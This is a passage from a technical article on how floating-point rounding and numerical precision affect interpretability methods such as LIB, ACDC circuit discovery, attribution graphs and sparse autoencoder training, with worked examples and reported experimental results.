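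LIB filtered out unused directions in small networks. In five networks trained on modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues counted the middle-layer features that received edges but sent none onwards, and found about 14 among the PCA directions and 3 among the LIB features. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers preserved almost all the accuracy. LIB also found one direction in each layer that was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles. In the final layer, that direction alone separated them nearly as well as the whole network did.

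Apollo Research called its work applying LIB to language models "mostly a negative result". In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but PCA did about as well, and the LIB features were no easier to interpret. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which LIB cannot represent at any numerical precision.

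### When the usual tolerance removes too much

The relative tolerance that would have been safer for LIB can fail in the opposite way if one direction holds most of the variance. Suppose activations have 2,048 coordinates and a total variance of 1, and the first principal component holds 94 per cent of it. The other 2,047 directions share 0.06, averaging 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ each. In float32, the usual tolerance for the covariance matrix is 0.94 × 2,048 × ε, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The average variance of the remaining directions is about an eighth of this, so the software treats a typical one as zero.

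The direction is nevertheless well resolved. If the software accumulated the covariance accurately before storing it in float32, the expected error is about 0.94 × ε, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The average remaining eigenvalue is about 260 times larger than this error, so the eigenvalue is accurate to within about half a per cent. At this width, the average remaining direction falls below the tolerance whenever the first component holds more than two-thirds of the variance, and at a width of 4,096 it does so whenever that share exceeds one-third.

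Such dominance is common. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few very large activations cause the first component to hold between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of language models. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 coordinates, the first component holds 96.4 per cent.

Applying the tolerance to the activations instead of their covariance can be worse, because the formula uses the larger dimension of the matrix, which here is the number of tokens. For five million tokens in float32, the tolerance is about 60 per cent of the largest singular value. In the example, no other direction can have a singular value above about 25 per cent of the largest, so the numerical rank would be one. With 2²³ tokens (about 8.4 million), the tolerance reaches the largest singular value and the rank becomes zero. In float64, the tolerance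 for five million tokens is about a billionth of the largest singular value, low enough to keep all the directions in the example.

### Mechanisms in small singular directions

Even a direction that is genuinely small may do something important. In GPT-2 Small, the *unembedding matrix*, whose rows are the unembedding vectors, turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits, and a gap-based cutoff would remove them.

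Some neurons in GPT-2's last layer, with unusually large output weights, write almost only to these near-empty directions. They affect the logits through the final layer normalization, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and a neuron adds a component of length 4 in the near-empty directions. The total length is now 5, so after normalization the useful part is three-fifths of what it would have been. A lead of 5 between the top two logits shrinks to 3, and the odds between the two tokens fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The top token stays the same but gets a lower probability.

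Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average activation, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on the loss for six of these *entropy neurons*, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect went through normalization in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

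Later studies confirm parts of this account and limit others. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling entropy neurons changed whether models answered from the prompt or from memorised knowledge, and that disabling random neurons had a smaller effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found SAE features in the same near-empty directions. Some strongly changed the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions, mainly through normalization, while others had a negligible effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) identified the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, where the proposed mechanism cannot operate. A neuron's alignment with these directions is therefore a good reason to test it but doesn't prove what it does.

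In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found another function for the same part of the spectrum. He called the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest unembedding singular values "dark", which in LLaMA2 13B means 256 of 5,120. An attention head's weights over the tokens must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy, so heads often put the surplus on the first token, which becomes an *attention sink*. Cancedda found that an early layer writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first position, and that this vector attracts the surplus attention.

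To test this, he removed bands of directions from the residual stream and measured the loss on 405 texts. When he kept just the leading 70 per cent of directions and the dark 5 per cent after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. In many early layers, removing the directions that were dark for both the input embedding and the unembedding raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. He then swapped the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. This left the first position unchanged, because it is the same in every text, and restoring the dark band no longer produced a sudden improvement. When he filtered only the first position, the sudden improvement returned.

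In both cases, the directions are small only as measured by the unembedding matrix. The activations along them can be very large, and other parts of the model, such as normalization and attention, respond to them. An analysis of activation variance would probably rank the attention-sink direction near the top.

Evidence on the models' internal weight matrices is more mixed. Staats and colleagues removed the singular values of Pythia-410M a tenth at a time. In the matrices on either side of its neurons, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle. The corresponding directions also lined up with directions in the activations, which rounding errors would not explain. In one such matrix of BERT, an older Google model with 768 coordinates, the outlying directions at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with their best-matching activation directions,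 compared with about 0.12 for a random direction.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Masking singular vectors in order, starting with those that had the smallest singular values, at first left performance almost unchanged. The timing of the removal may explain some of the disagreement. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest singular values from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes/no questions hardly changed its final accuracy, while removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) concludes that the literature does not agree on any simple account of what large and small singular values each do.

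### Sweeping the cutoff

No formula finds the right cutoff in every case, so the practical approach is to repeat the analysis at many cutoffs. A sensible range starts slightly below εσ₁ and rises by factors of ten until the cutoff removes directions that clearly matter. At each cutoff, the researcher records the number of directions that remain, the result of interest, and the model's loss using only those directions.

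Changing the cutoff may change the number of directions kept, but it should not change the claimed result. If the claim is about an edge, the edge's strength should stay the same. If it is about a subspace, the projection matrix P = VVᵀ should stay the same, even if the individual axes rotate.

Higher precision makes it easier to find a stable range of cutoffs. Suppose one direction has a true eigenvalue of zero, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶ times the largest. In float64, rounding changes the zero to about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, so every relative cutoff from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁷ keeps the same directions. In float32, rounding changes it to about 10⁻⁷, only a factor of ten below the eigenvalue at 10⁻⁶.

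If the result plateaus over a range of cutoffs, the directions with eigenvalues in that range don't affect it. The number of remaining directions matters because the plateau is trivial if the range contains no eigenvalues. Looking for a plateau also can't detect errors in the directions with larger eigenvalues, such as those caused by too few samples or a wrong formula for the edges.

Directions below the lowest eigenvalue kept may still be important. When Cancedda filtered the output of an early layer in LLaMA2 13B, the loss remained poor as he restored more of the leading directions, and recovered only when he included the last 5 per cent. Someone who had stopped at 90 per cent would have seen a fairly steady result and missed the mechanism. They could have detected the problem from the model's loss, which was still far above that of the unfiltered model.

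A result that changes with the cutoff may come from rounding error or from a real mechanism in the directions that the cutoff adds or removes. Recomputing the eigenvalues in float64 from the same activations shows whether those directions are well resolved. The researcher can then remove only those directions from the running model and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

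## False and missing edges in circuit discovery

Circuit discovery uses a threshold to decide which edges stay in the circuit. Rounding can push a meaningless edge's score above the threshold, creating a false edge, or a real edge's score below it, creating a missing edge.

### How ACDC scores an edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm starts with the whole network as its candidate circuit and works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. After each patch it measures D, the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the candidate circuit's, averaged over the prompts. ACDC deletes the edge if

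D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ,

where τ is the threshold. It tests the next edge on whatever circuit remains, so an early mistake can affect later decisions.

The score is a small difference between two larger divergences, so cancellation can expose earlier rounding errors. Both divergences also tend to grow as ACDC deletes edges. In indirect object identification (IOI), a common test, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then gives someone a present, and it has to supply the recipient's name, "John". *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of 0.79 for ACDC's circuit on this task in GPT-2 Small. Near 0.79, adjacent bf16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, so software that stored the divergences in bf16 could not reliably register a change of 0.001. Adjacent float32 numbers there are 0.00000006 apart.

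### The noise floor of an edge

Rounding in the logits usually matters more. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart in bf16, 0.0078 in fp16 and about 0.000001 in float32. Suppose a researcher scores edges by the change in one logit in this range, with a threshold of 0.001. That threshold is about a thousand times the float32 spacing but only a sixtieth of the bf16 spacing, so in bf16 the measured effect on any single prompt is either zero or at least 60 times the threshold.

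The step also depends on the model. In a GitHub issue, *Pythia 160M is giving unreasonable logit values*, danielmisrael reports that the largest logits are around 10 in Pythia-410M and much larger in Pythia-160M. A threshold that is reasonable for one model can therefore be meaningless for another, even in the same format.

With KL divergence, the effect of rounding depends on how far the circuit's output already is from the model's. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the full model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. If the circuit also gives it 0.9, an error of 0.0625 in the difference between the two logits changes the divergence by only 0.00018, because the divergence is at its minimum there and grows with the square of the error. If the circuit gives it 0.5, the same error changes the divergence by about 0.025, or 140 times as much. The noise floor can therefore rise during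 a run, and a threshold that was high enough for the first edges may be far too low for the last.

Rounding can also create false edges when the KL divergence is near zero. The divergence cannot be negative, so small random errors in the logits always push it up. If rounding to bf16 gives independent errors to logits between 8 and 16, it adds up to about 0.0003 to the divergence between two otherwise identical sets of predictions. ACDC starts with the full model, whose divergence from itself is exactly zero. If τ is below 0.0003, ACDC can keep the first edge whose removal disturbs the rounding for that reason alone. The candidate circuit is then still the full model, so the next edge's score is inflated in the same way. In the worst case, ACDC keeps nearly every edge. With a higher τ, it deletes the first edge, and the divergences before and after each later removal both include the extra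 0.0003, which roughly cancels. The thresholds in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* started at 0.00025, which would be risky in bf16 but harmless in float32.

The formula for KL divergence also involves cancellation, because it adds positive and negative terms that nearly balance. A thread on PyTorch's forum, *KL divergence negative with AMP*, compares the logits (1, 2, 3) with (1.01, 2, 3). The positive terms add up to 0.000823 and the negative one is −0.000819, so the true divergence is about 0.000004. With the inputs in fp16, neither of PyTorch's two functions for KL divergence gave the right answer. The user who started the thread got negative divergences in more than 40 per cent of cases with automatic mixed precision, which runs some operations in 16 bits, and in less than 1 per cent without it. KL divergence can't be negative, so a negative result is a warning that the measurement has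 reached its noise floor.

How far the threshold must be above the noise depends on the number of edges. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 in the graph that Conmy and colleagues used, and ACDC kept 68 of them for a task called Greater-Than. If the noise in each score were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the threshold, about 730 useless edges would pass by chance. With a standard deviation of a quarter of the threshold, about one would. (An edge whose replacement changes nothing after rounding scores exactly zero, so these figures are upper estimates.)

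However, raising the threshold can also remove genuine parts of a circuit. The IOI circuit contains "negative" attention heads, which push against the correct answer, and Conmy and colleagues recovered them only with very small thresholds.

### How averaging can create weak edges

Averaging over prompts shrinks random errors only if the measured effects are averaged with their signs. Suppose rounding gives each prompt's measured effect a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly what rounding four bf16 logits between 8 and 16 would contribute. The error in the signed average over n prompts is then 0.04/√n. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 1,600 prompts, and reducing it to 0.00025 takes 25,600.

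If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, the average for an edge with no effect settles at about 0.032 however many prompts there are. A root-mean-square score settles at 0.04. Every edge that disturbs the rounding then gets a small positive weight, and more data only makes that weight look more precise. Strong edges hardly change, since a true effect of 0.5 gets a root-mean-square score of √(0.5² + 0.04²), or 0.5016. The bias is therefore worst among the weak edges, where the researcher has to decide which ones to keep.

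Published descriptions of ACDC differ on how the score is calculated. The original algorithm averages over prompts and then takes a signed difference, while Wang and colleagues define the score as the average of each prompt's absolute change. Conmy and colleagues also tried taking the absolute value after averaging. This rule did worse than KL divergence at recovering the IOI circuit, but they do not attribute this to rounding.

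Unsigned scores can detect edges whose effects cancel across prompts. An edge that raises a logit on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a signed average of zero, even if it matters on every prompt. Researchers can keep such edges without the bias by measuring each prompt's effect twice, at two batch sizes that round differently, and averaging the product of the two measurements over prompts. If the two errors are independent, they average to zero in the product while the squared effect remains. Alternatively, researchers can subtract a noise level measured by patching in an unchanged activation.

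### Circuit discovery in 8 bits

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how precision affects ACDC. They wanted to speed it up, since it took 99 minutes on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. They first rounded all the weights and activations from 32 bits to 8. Their own method, PAHQ, took 21 minutes. It keeps the attention head under test in float32, runs the other heads in 8 bits and uses bf16 for everything outside attention.

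They compared the edges found at 21 thresholds, from 0.001 to 3.16, with circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the hand-identified circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. Besides IOI, the tasks were Greater-Than, where a model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and Docstring, where it completes the documentation of a Python function. The table gives the AUC with KL divergence as the measure.

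| Method | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC in 32 bits | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ACDC with everything in 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Rounding everything to 8 bits made ACDC perform roughly at chance. In another test, on IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the tested head at high precision and varied the precision of the rest of the network. The AUC was 0.61 with 4 bits, 0.93 with 8 and 0.96 with 16. Later layers therefore also need enough precision, or the head's effect disappears before it reaches the logits.

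Conmy and colleagues, who used the same tasks, warn that the hand-made circuits used as the standard probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. They also got an AUC of 0.869 for ordinary ACDC on IOI, while Wang and colleagues got 0.98. Even within *PAHQ*, the 8-bit version scores 0.96 in one comparison and 0.93 in another. The choice of prompts could explain differences of a few hundredths, but not a fall from 0.98 to 0.53.

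It is less clear that the tested head's precision explains the recovery. Compared with the fully 8-bit version, PAHQ also moves everything outside attention from 8 bits to bf16. A run with those parts in bf16 and the tested head in 8 bits would separate the two changes, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. There is some reason to suspect the residual stream. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to E4M3 with one scale for all tensors. Its perplexity stayed near the original 10.19 when they rounded only the inputs to matrix multiplications, but rose to at least 12.59 when they also rounded the residual connections.

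### Whether underflow deletes edges or keeps them

Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on underflow, which turns small effects into zero, and on absorption in the residual stream. They write that underflow causes the algorithm to "fail in pruning the edge", which suggests that the edge stays in the circuit. But under their formula, underflow deletes edges, because ACDC removes every edge whose score is below the threshold, and zero is below any positive threshold. Absorption also deletes edges when it wipes out the difference between the clean and patched runs.

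The paper also gives 2⁻⁶ as the smallest step in E4M3, but that is the smallest normal number. *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (2026) lists seven subnormal values below it, spaced 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) apart. For an edge's effect on the output, neither figure is the relevant one, because the steps grow with the size of the number. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 values are 1 apart. An edge that raises a logit there by 0.1 will have no measured effect about nine times in ten, and an effect of 1 the rest of the time. Coarse rounding can therefore create false edges as well as missing ones. (The formula that Wang and colleagues give for their rounding has evenly spaced levels, as in an integer format, so the errors in their 8-bit runs may have been distributed differently.)

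Their results suggest that missing edges were the bigger problem. They also measured *faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces by itself. This measure does not depend on the hand-made circuits. On IOI, faithfulness was 0.92 for ordinary ACDC, 0.85 for PAHQ and 0.27 for the fully 8-bit version. Extra edges usually leave more of the model intact, so a circuit with many false edges and no missing ones should have scored well.

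### Gradient-based scores

Edge attribution patching scores an edge by multiplying the change in what it carries by a gradient. It never subtracts two outputs, so it avoids the largest source of cancellation in ACDC. Floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero, so a bf16 score of 0.00001 can have two correct digits, while patching with bf16 logits would give 0 or 0.0625 for the same edge. Subtracting the corrupted activation from the clean one can still expose rounding errors if the two are nearly equal.

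Gradient-based edge scores fail when the metric is KL divergence and the gradient is taken at the clean run, before any patching. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the circuit's logits is q − p, where q is the circuit's probabilities and p is the full model's. At the clean run the two are equal, so every edge should score zero. But if the software computed p and q at different batch sizes, q − p consists of rounding error, and ranking the edges by the resulting scores would produce a circuit made entirely of noise. A researcher can avoid this by using a logit difference or by taking the gradient at the corrupted run.

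The main weakness of edge attribution patching is that it extrapolates in a straight line. In GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that its circuits had a divergence of 3.20 on the IOI task, against 0.85 for PAHQ. *Integrated gradients* reduces the extrapolation error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean activations. For example, x³ changes by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 gives an estimate of 3, while averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal intervals gives 0.99, and using fifty intervals gives 0.9999.

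With enough points, the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in output, a property called *completeness*. The difference between the sum and the total change, called the *residual*, helps identify the source of an error. In the example, the residual shrinks a hundredfold when the number of points grows tenfold, as expected for an approximation error. A residual from rounding stops shrinking at a level set by the number format.

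### The completeness check for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues designed their attribution graphs to be complete without any averaging. For each prompt, they fix attention patterns and normalization scales at the values the model computed. They also add *error nodes*, which contain what their learned features fail to reconstruct. The input to each feature is then a linear function of everything before it, so a feature's incoming edges, including those from error nodes and token embeddings, must add up to its input before the activation function.

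*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, tests a linear graph of a toy model with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The largest residual was 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁵, five times the machine epsilon of float64, so rounding explains it. The post then suppresses one feature and compares the graph's predictions with the actual changes. The squared error was 0.6 per cent of the size of the true change one layer later, and 37 per cent two layers later. Most of this error came from about 20 features per layer crossing their activation thresholds, which a linear graph cannot represent at any numerical precision.

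Rounding errors scale with the sizes of the edges, not with their total, so a residual is best compared with the sum of the edges' absolute values. If the absolute values of the incoming edges add up to 1,000 but the edges largely cancel to leave a total of 2, a residual of 0.0001 is normal in float32, and in bf16 the residual could exceed the total. To find the cause of a larger residual, the researcher can repeat the calculation in float64. A residual caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of up to about 500 million, while one caused by a forgotten bias or a wrong formula will stay the same.

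Passing the check shows that the sums are right, but individual edges may still be meaningless. The error nodes make the graph match the model by construction and absorb any rounding difference between the model and its replacement. Unrelated features can also have real but useless edges between them. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.016, and rounding both vectors to bf16 changes it by only about 0.00004. Most of the weak edges in such a graph are therefore more likely to come from interference between unrelated features than from rounding. Pruning gives these edges extra influence because it makes all edge weights positive, so weak edges can't cancel.

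### Documented problems in the tools

Many researchers extract circuits with TransformerLens, a library that for years used its own reimplementation of each model. glerzing (2023) compared TransformerLens with Hugging Face's library, the usual way to run open models, while adding support for 16-bit formats in *Support for reduced precision (#104)*. Given the prompt " Unable", Pythia-70M in bf16 assigned the next token " to" a probability of 0.836 in TransformerLens and 0.002 in Hugging Face. The automated test still passed because it only checked that the correct token's probability was not much lower in TransformerLens than in Hugging Face.

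A single rounding step could account for the whole difference. This model's bf16 logits typically move in steps of 8, and lowering one by 8 would reduce a probability of 0.836 to 0.0017. A researcher patching this model in bf16 could see a change that large from an edge that has almost no real effect.

glerzing attributed most of the remaining differences between the libraries to einsum, a general function for multiplying arrays, which TransformerLens used where Hugging Face used standard linear layers. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.10.0 removed many of these calls and "greatly improves model implementation accuracy".

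TransformerLens also rewrites a model's weights by default, for example by merging normalization weights into the next layer. This doesn't change the model's predictions in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 the new weights are rounded again. The library's source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*) includes a warning to skip this processing at reduced precision. For Pythia-70M, however, one part of the processing should help. Centring the unembedding matrix subtracts the same amount from every logit, which should remove most of the large offset and make the rounding steps much finer. Doing both the processing and the analysis in float32 avoids the tradeoff between centring the logits and rounding the weights again.

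Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, are especially sensitive to numerical error because a tiny error can change which ones a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral in half precision, the logit errors relative to the original implementation had a standard deviation of about 0.002, twice the lowest threshold in the *PAHQ* experiments.

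Version 3 of TransformerLens runs the Hugging Face model itself and keeps its original weights by default, so its activations differ from those of older versions. Activations can differ even within Hugging Face's library, depending on how the model is loaded. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, loaded a model directly in bf16, then loaded it again and converted it to bf16 afterward, and got different activations and logits. Bakshi did not find the cause. One possibility is that the later conversion also rounds constants, such as those for encoding token positions, that direct loading leaves in float32.

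*Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes an open-source library of the same name for attribution graphs. The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the model's own format as the default, so the library analyzes a bf16 model in bf16 unless the user asks for float32. If bf16 is the reference computation, the forward pass should stay in bf16, but the edge calculations can use float32.

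## Features that change when the data are rounded

Researchers train SAEs on activations from millions of tokens or more, and rounding those activations can save a lot of disk space. Rounding to fp16 hardly changes an existing SAE's feature activations, but retraining the SAE on the rounded data replaces about two in five of its features.

### Fixed and retrained SAEs

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) tested both on GPT-2 Small. Yeung stored the float32 activations of layer 6 for 20 million tokens, about 15 billion numbers, and trained a TopK SAE on them with 12,288 features, 32 active per token. Yeung then altered the stored numbers in various ways.

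In the *frozen-SAE test*, the original SAE processes the altered activations, and the researcher correlates each feature's activations with the original ones. In the *retraining test*, a new SAE starts from the same initial weights and trains on the same tokens in the same order, so only the alterations can change the result. Yeung counted an original feature as recovered if some feature in the new SAE correlated with it above 0.9 on held-out text. Features active on fewer than one token in a thousand did not count.

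| Change | Size relative to the activations | Mean correlation, frozen SAE | Features recovered by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| One ulp on 77 values | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.000000 | 69.9% |
| One ulp on 15,335 values (one in a million) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.000000 | 70.5% |
| Random noise on every value | 10⁻⁷ | 1.000000 | 66.0% |
| Random noise on every value | 10⁻⁴ | 0.99999 | 60.6% |
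| Rounding to fp16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| Random noise on every value | 10⁻² | 0.99855 | 51.2% |
| Rounding to 4 bits, one scale per token | 0.46 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| New random seed, same data | – | – | 23.0% |

The frozen-SAE test is the right one for a researcher who only wants to run an existing SAE on stored activations, and fp16 passes it easily. But the test can't predict how many features will be recovered when an SAE is retrained. The frozen correlation was 0.9992 in both GPT-2 and a layer of Pythia-1.4B, yet retraining recovered 54 per cent of features in GPT-2 and 38 per cent in the Pythia layer.

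### Why tiny changes cost so much

Moving one value in a million by a single ulp caused three quarters as much loss as rounding to fp16, though the change was about a hundred million times smaller. Moving 77 values had about the same effect. If fp16's coarse steps were creating false features, such small changes should have done much less harm. The altered values were all still in float32, so low precision did not cause these losses. Increasing the random noise a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, added only another 5.4 percentage points to the loss.

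The features are therefore lost mainly because training is unstable, so almost any early disturbance makes the SAE learn a different set. Training in float64 would probably change many features too, and there is no reason to think the new ones would be closer to what GPT-2 uses.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found the same kind of instability in ordinary networks. They trained an image classifier twice, changing one initial weight between runs by the smallest step float32 allows. After three passes through the data, one model was 41 per cent accurate and the other 31 per cent. Both ended at about 90 per cent, but across many such runs the final models differed almost as much as models with entirely different initial weights. SAEs seem less unstable, because Yeung's smallest changes still preserved about three times as many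 features as a new seed did.

One result in the retraining test seems to contradict this. When Yeung changed a single value by one ulp, the new SAE recovered 99.98 per cent of the features, probably because of when that value entered training. It entered at step 112, where rounding soon erased its effect on the weights, and again at step 4,970 of 8,000. Separately, Yeung added noise of 10⁻⁷ to one batch of data. Adding it at the first step reduced the recovered share to 64.7 per cent, slightly below the 66.0 per cent recovered when every batch had noise. Adding it at step 4,000 left the share at 99.9 per cent. The SAE's features seem to become fixed early in training, although Yeung tested this with only one seed and tried no steps between 0 and 4,000.

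Many of the lost features had shifted rather than disappeared. Lowering the matching threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the share of features recovered after the one-in-a-million change from 70.5 to 89.8 per cent, and the share recovered with a new seed from 23.0 to 59.4 per cent.

### A ceiling and a floor

A figure such as 60.6 per cent is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the threshold, the layer and the length of training. Yeung therefore compares each format with two controls. Retraining on identical bytes with the same seed gives the *ceiling*, which was exactly 100 per cent on both a laptop and an A100. Retraining on the original data with new seeds gives the *floor*. A format that scores above the floor changes the features less than the choice of seed does, and that choice is arbitrary and unavoidable.

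By this standard, fp16 recovers 2.6 times as many features as a new seed does, while plain 4-bit rounding recovers only 0.7 times as many. The rounding itself causes the 4-bit failure. A few coordinates of GPT-2's activations are very large, so a single scale per token leaves few distinct levels for the rest. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before rounding raises the share of features recovered from about 16 to 38 per cent without changing the file size.

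Yeung also recommends a third control, the one-in-a-million change, which shows how much loss any disturbance would cause. Without it, a researcher might attribute the whole 39-point loss to fp16. It would also be wrong to subtract the 29.5 points lost to the tiny change, because the two kinds of loss are not necessarily additive. Together, the controls require four extra training runs and two evaluation passes.

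The format the language model runs in matters, as well as the format its activations are stored in. Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16 and stored the activations in float32. This changed the activations by about 1 per cent, the usual level of bf16 noise, and SAEs trained on them recovered 49.7 to 51.2 per cent of the features across three seeds. Running the model in float32 and storing the activations in a carefully designed 8-bit format recovered slightly more, 51.6 to 53.8 per cent. With three times as much training, the results were too close to tell apart.

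Training for ten times as many steps also raised the floor, the share recovered with a new seed, from 23.0 to 42.3 per cent, and lowered the share recovered from fp16 data from 60.6 to 50.6 per cent. The gap shrank from 38 points to 8. Different seeds agreed more after longer training, and the small fp16 disturbance probably had more time to grow. Yeung's longest runs processed 328 million tokens, counting repeats, whereas Google trained each of its public Gemma Scope SAEs on at least 4 billion, so the exact percentages may differ at that scale. They also depend on the type of SAE. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold instead of keeping the top k, fp16 recovered 26.4 per cent and a new seed about 24.

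### Features that depend on the seed

The low floor was expected. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. The encoder direction determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia-160M, and larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased sharing. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the total size of the feature activations shared more than TopK SAEs.

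Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

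Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappears. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features were active less often and more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

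Rounding the data mostly changes features that would also change with a new random seed. In Yeung's experiment, 774 of the 4,860 features reappeared under both of the other seeds. Retraining on data rounded to fp16 recovered 95.7 per cent of those 774 features and 54 per cent of the rest.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features span much the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, even though the individual features are not reproducible. Each SAE may be learning different axes for the same subspace, as PCA does when eigenvalues are equal. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

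Yeung's results support this account for the lost features as a group but not individually. The subspace spanned by the lost features fitted the retrained SAE's unmatched features about 90 per cent as well as it fitted the original SAE's features, compared with about 30 per cent for a random subspace. If the retrained SAE had only mixed a few old features differently, a weighted sum of a few of its features should reproduce a lost one. Sums of four features reproduced only 12 to 15 per cent of the lost features, whether the loss came from a one-ulp change, fp16 or a new seed.

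Reconstruction error barely reflects these changes in features. In Yeung's experiments, formats that recovered between 37.6 and 60.6 per cent of the features all left between 13.5 and 13.7 per cent of the variance unexplained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality but only 2 per cent of the same features, and 50 million tokens gave 29 per cent. They also proved that more data makes two SAEs converge on the same features if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either of these two conditions.

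### Rounding the model's weights

Rounding a model's weights is a common way to make it cheaper to run, and a fixed SAE can also show how this changes the model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and ran public SAEs on the resulting activations. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those from the original model on the same text.

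| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

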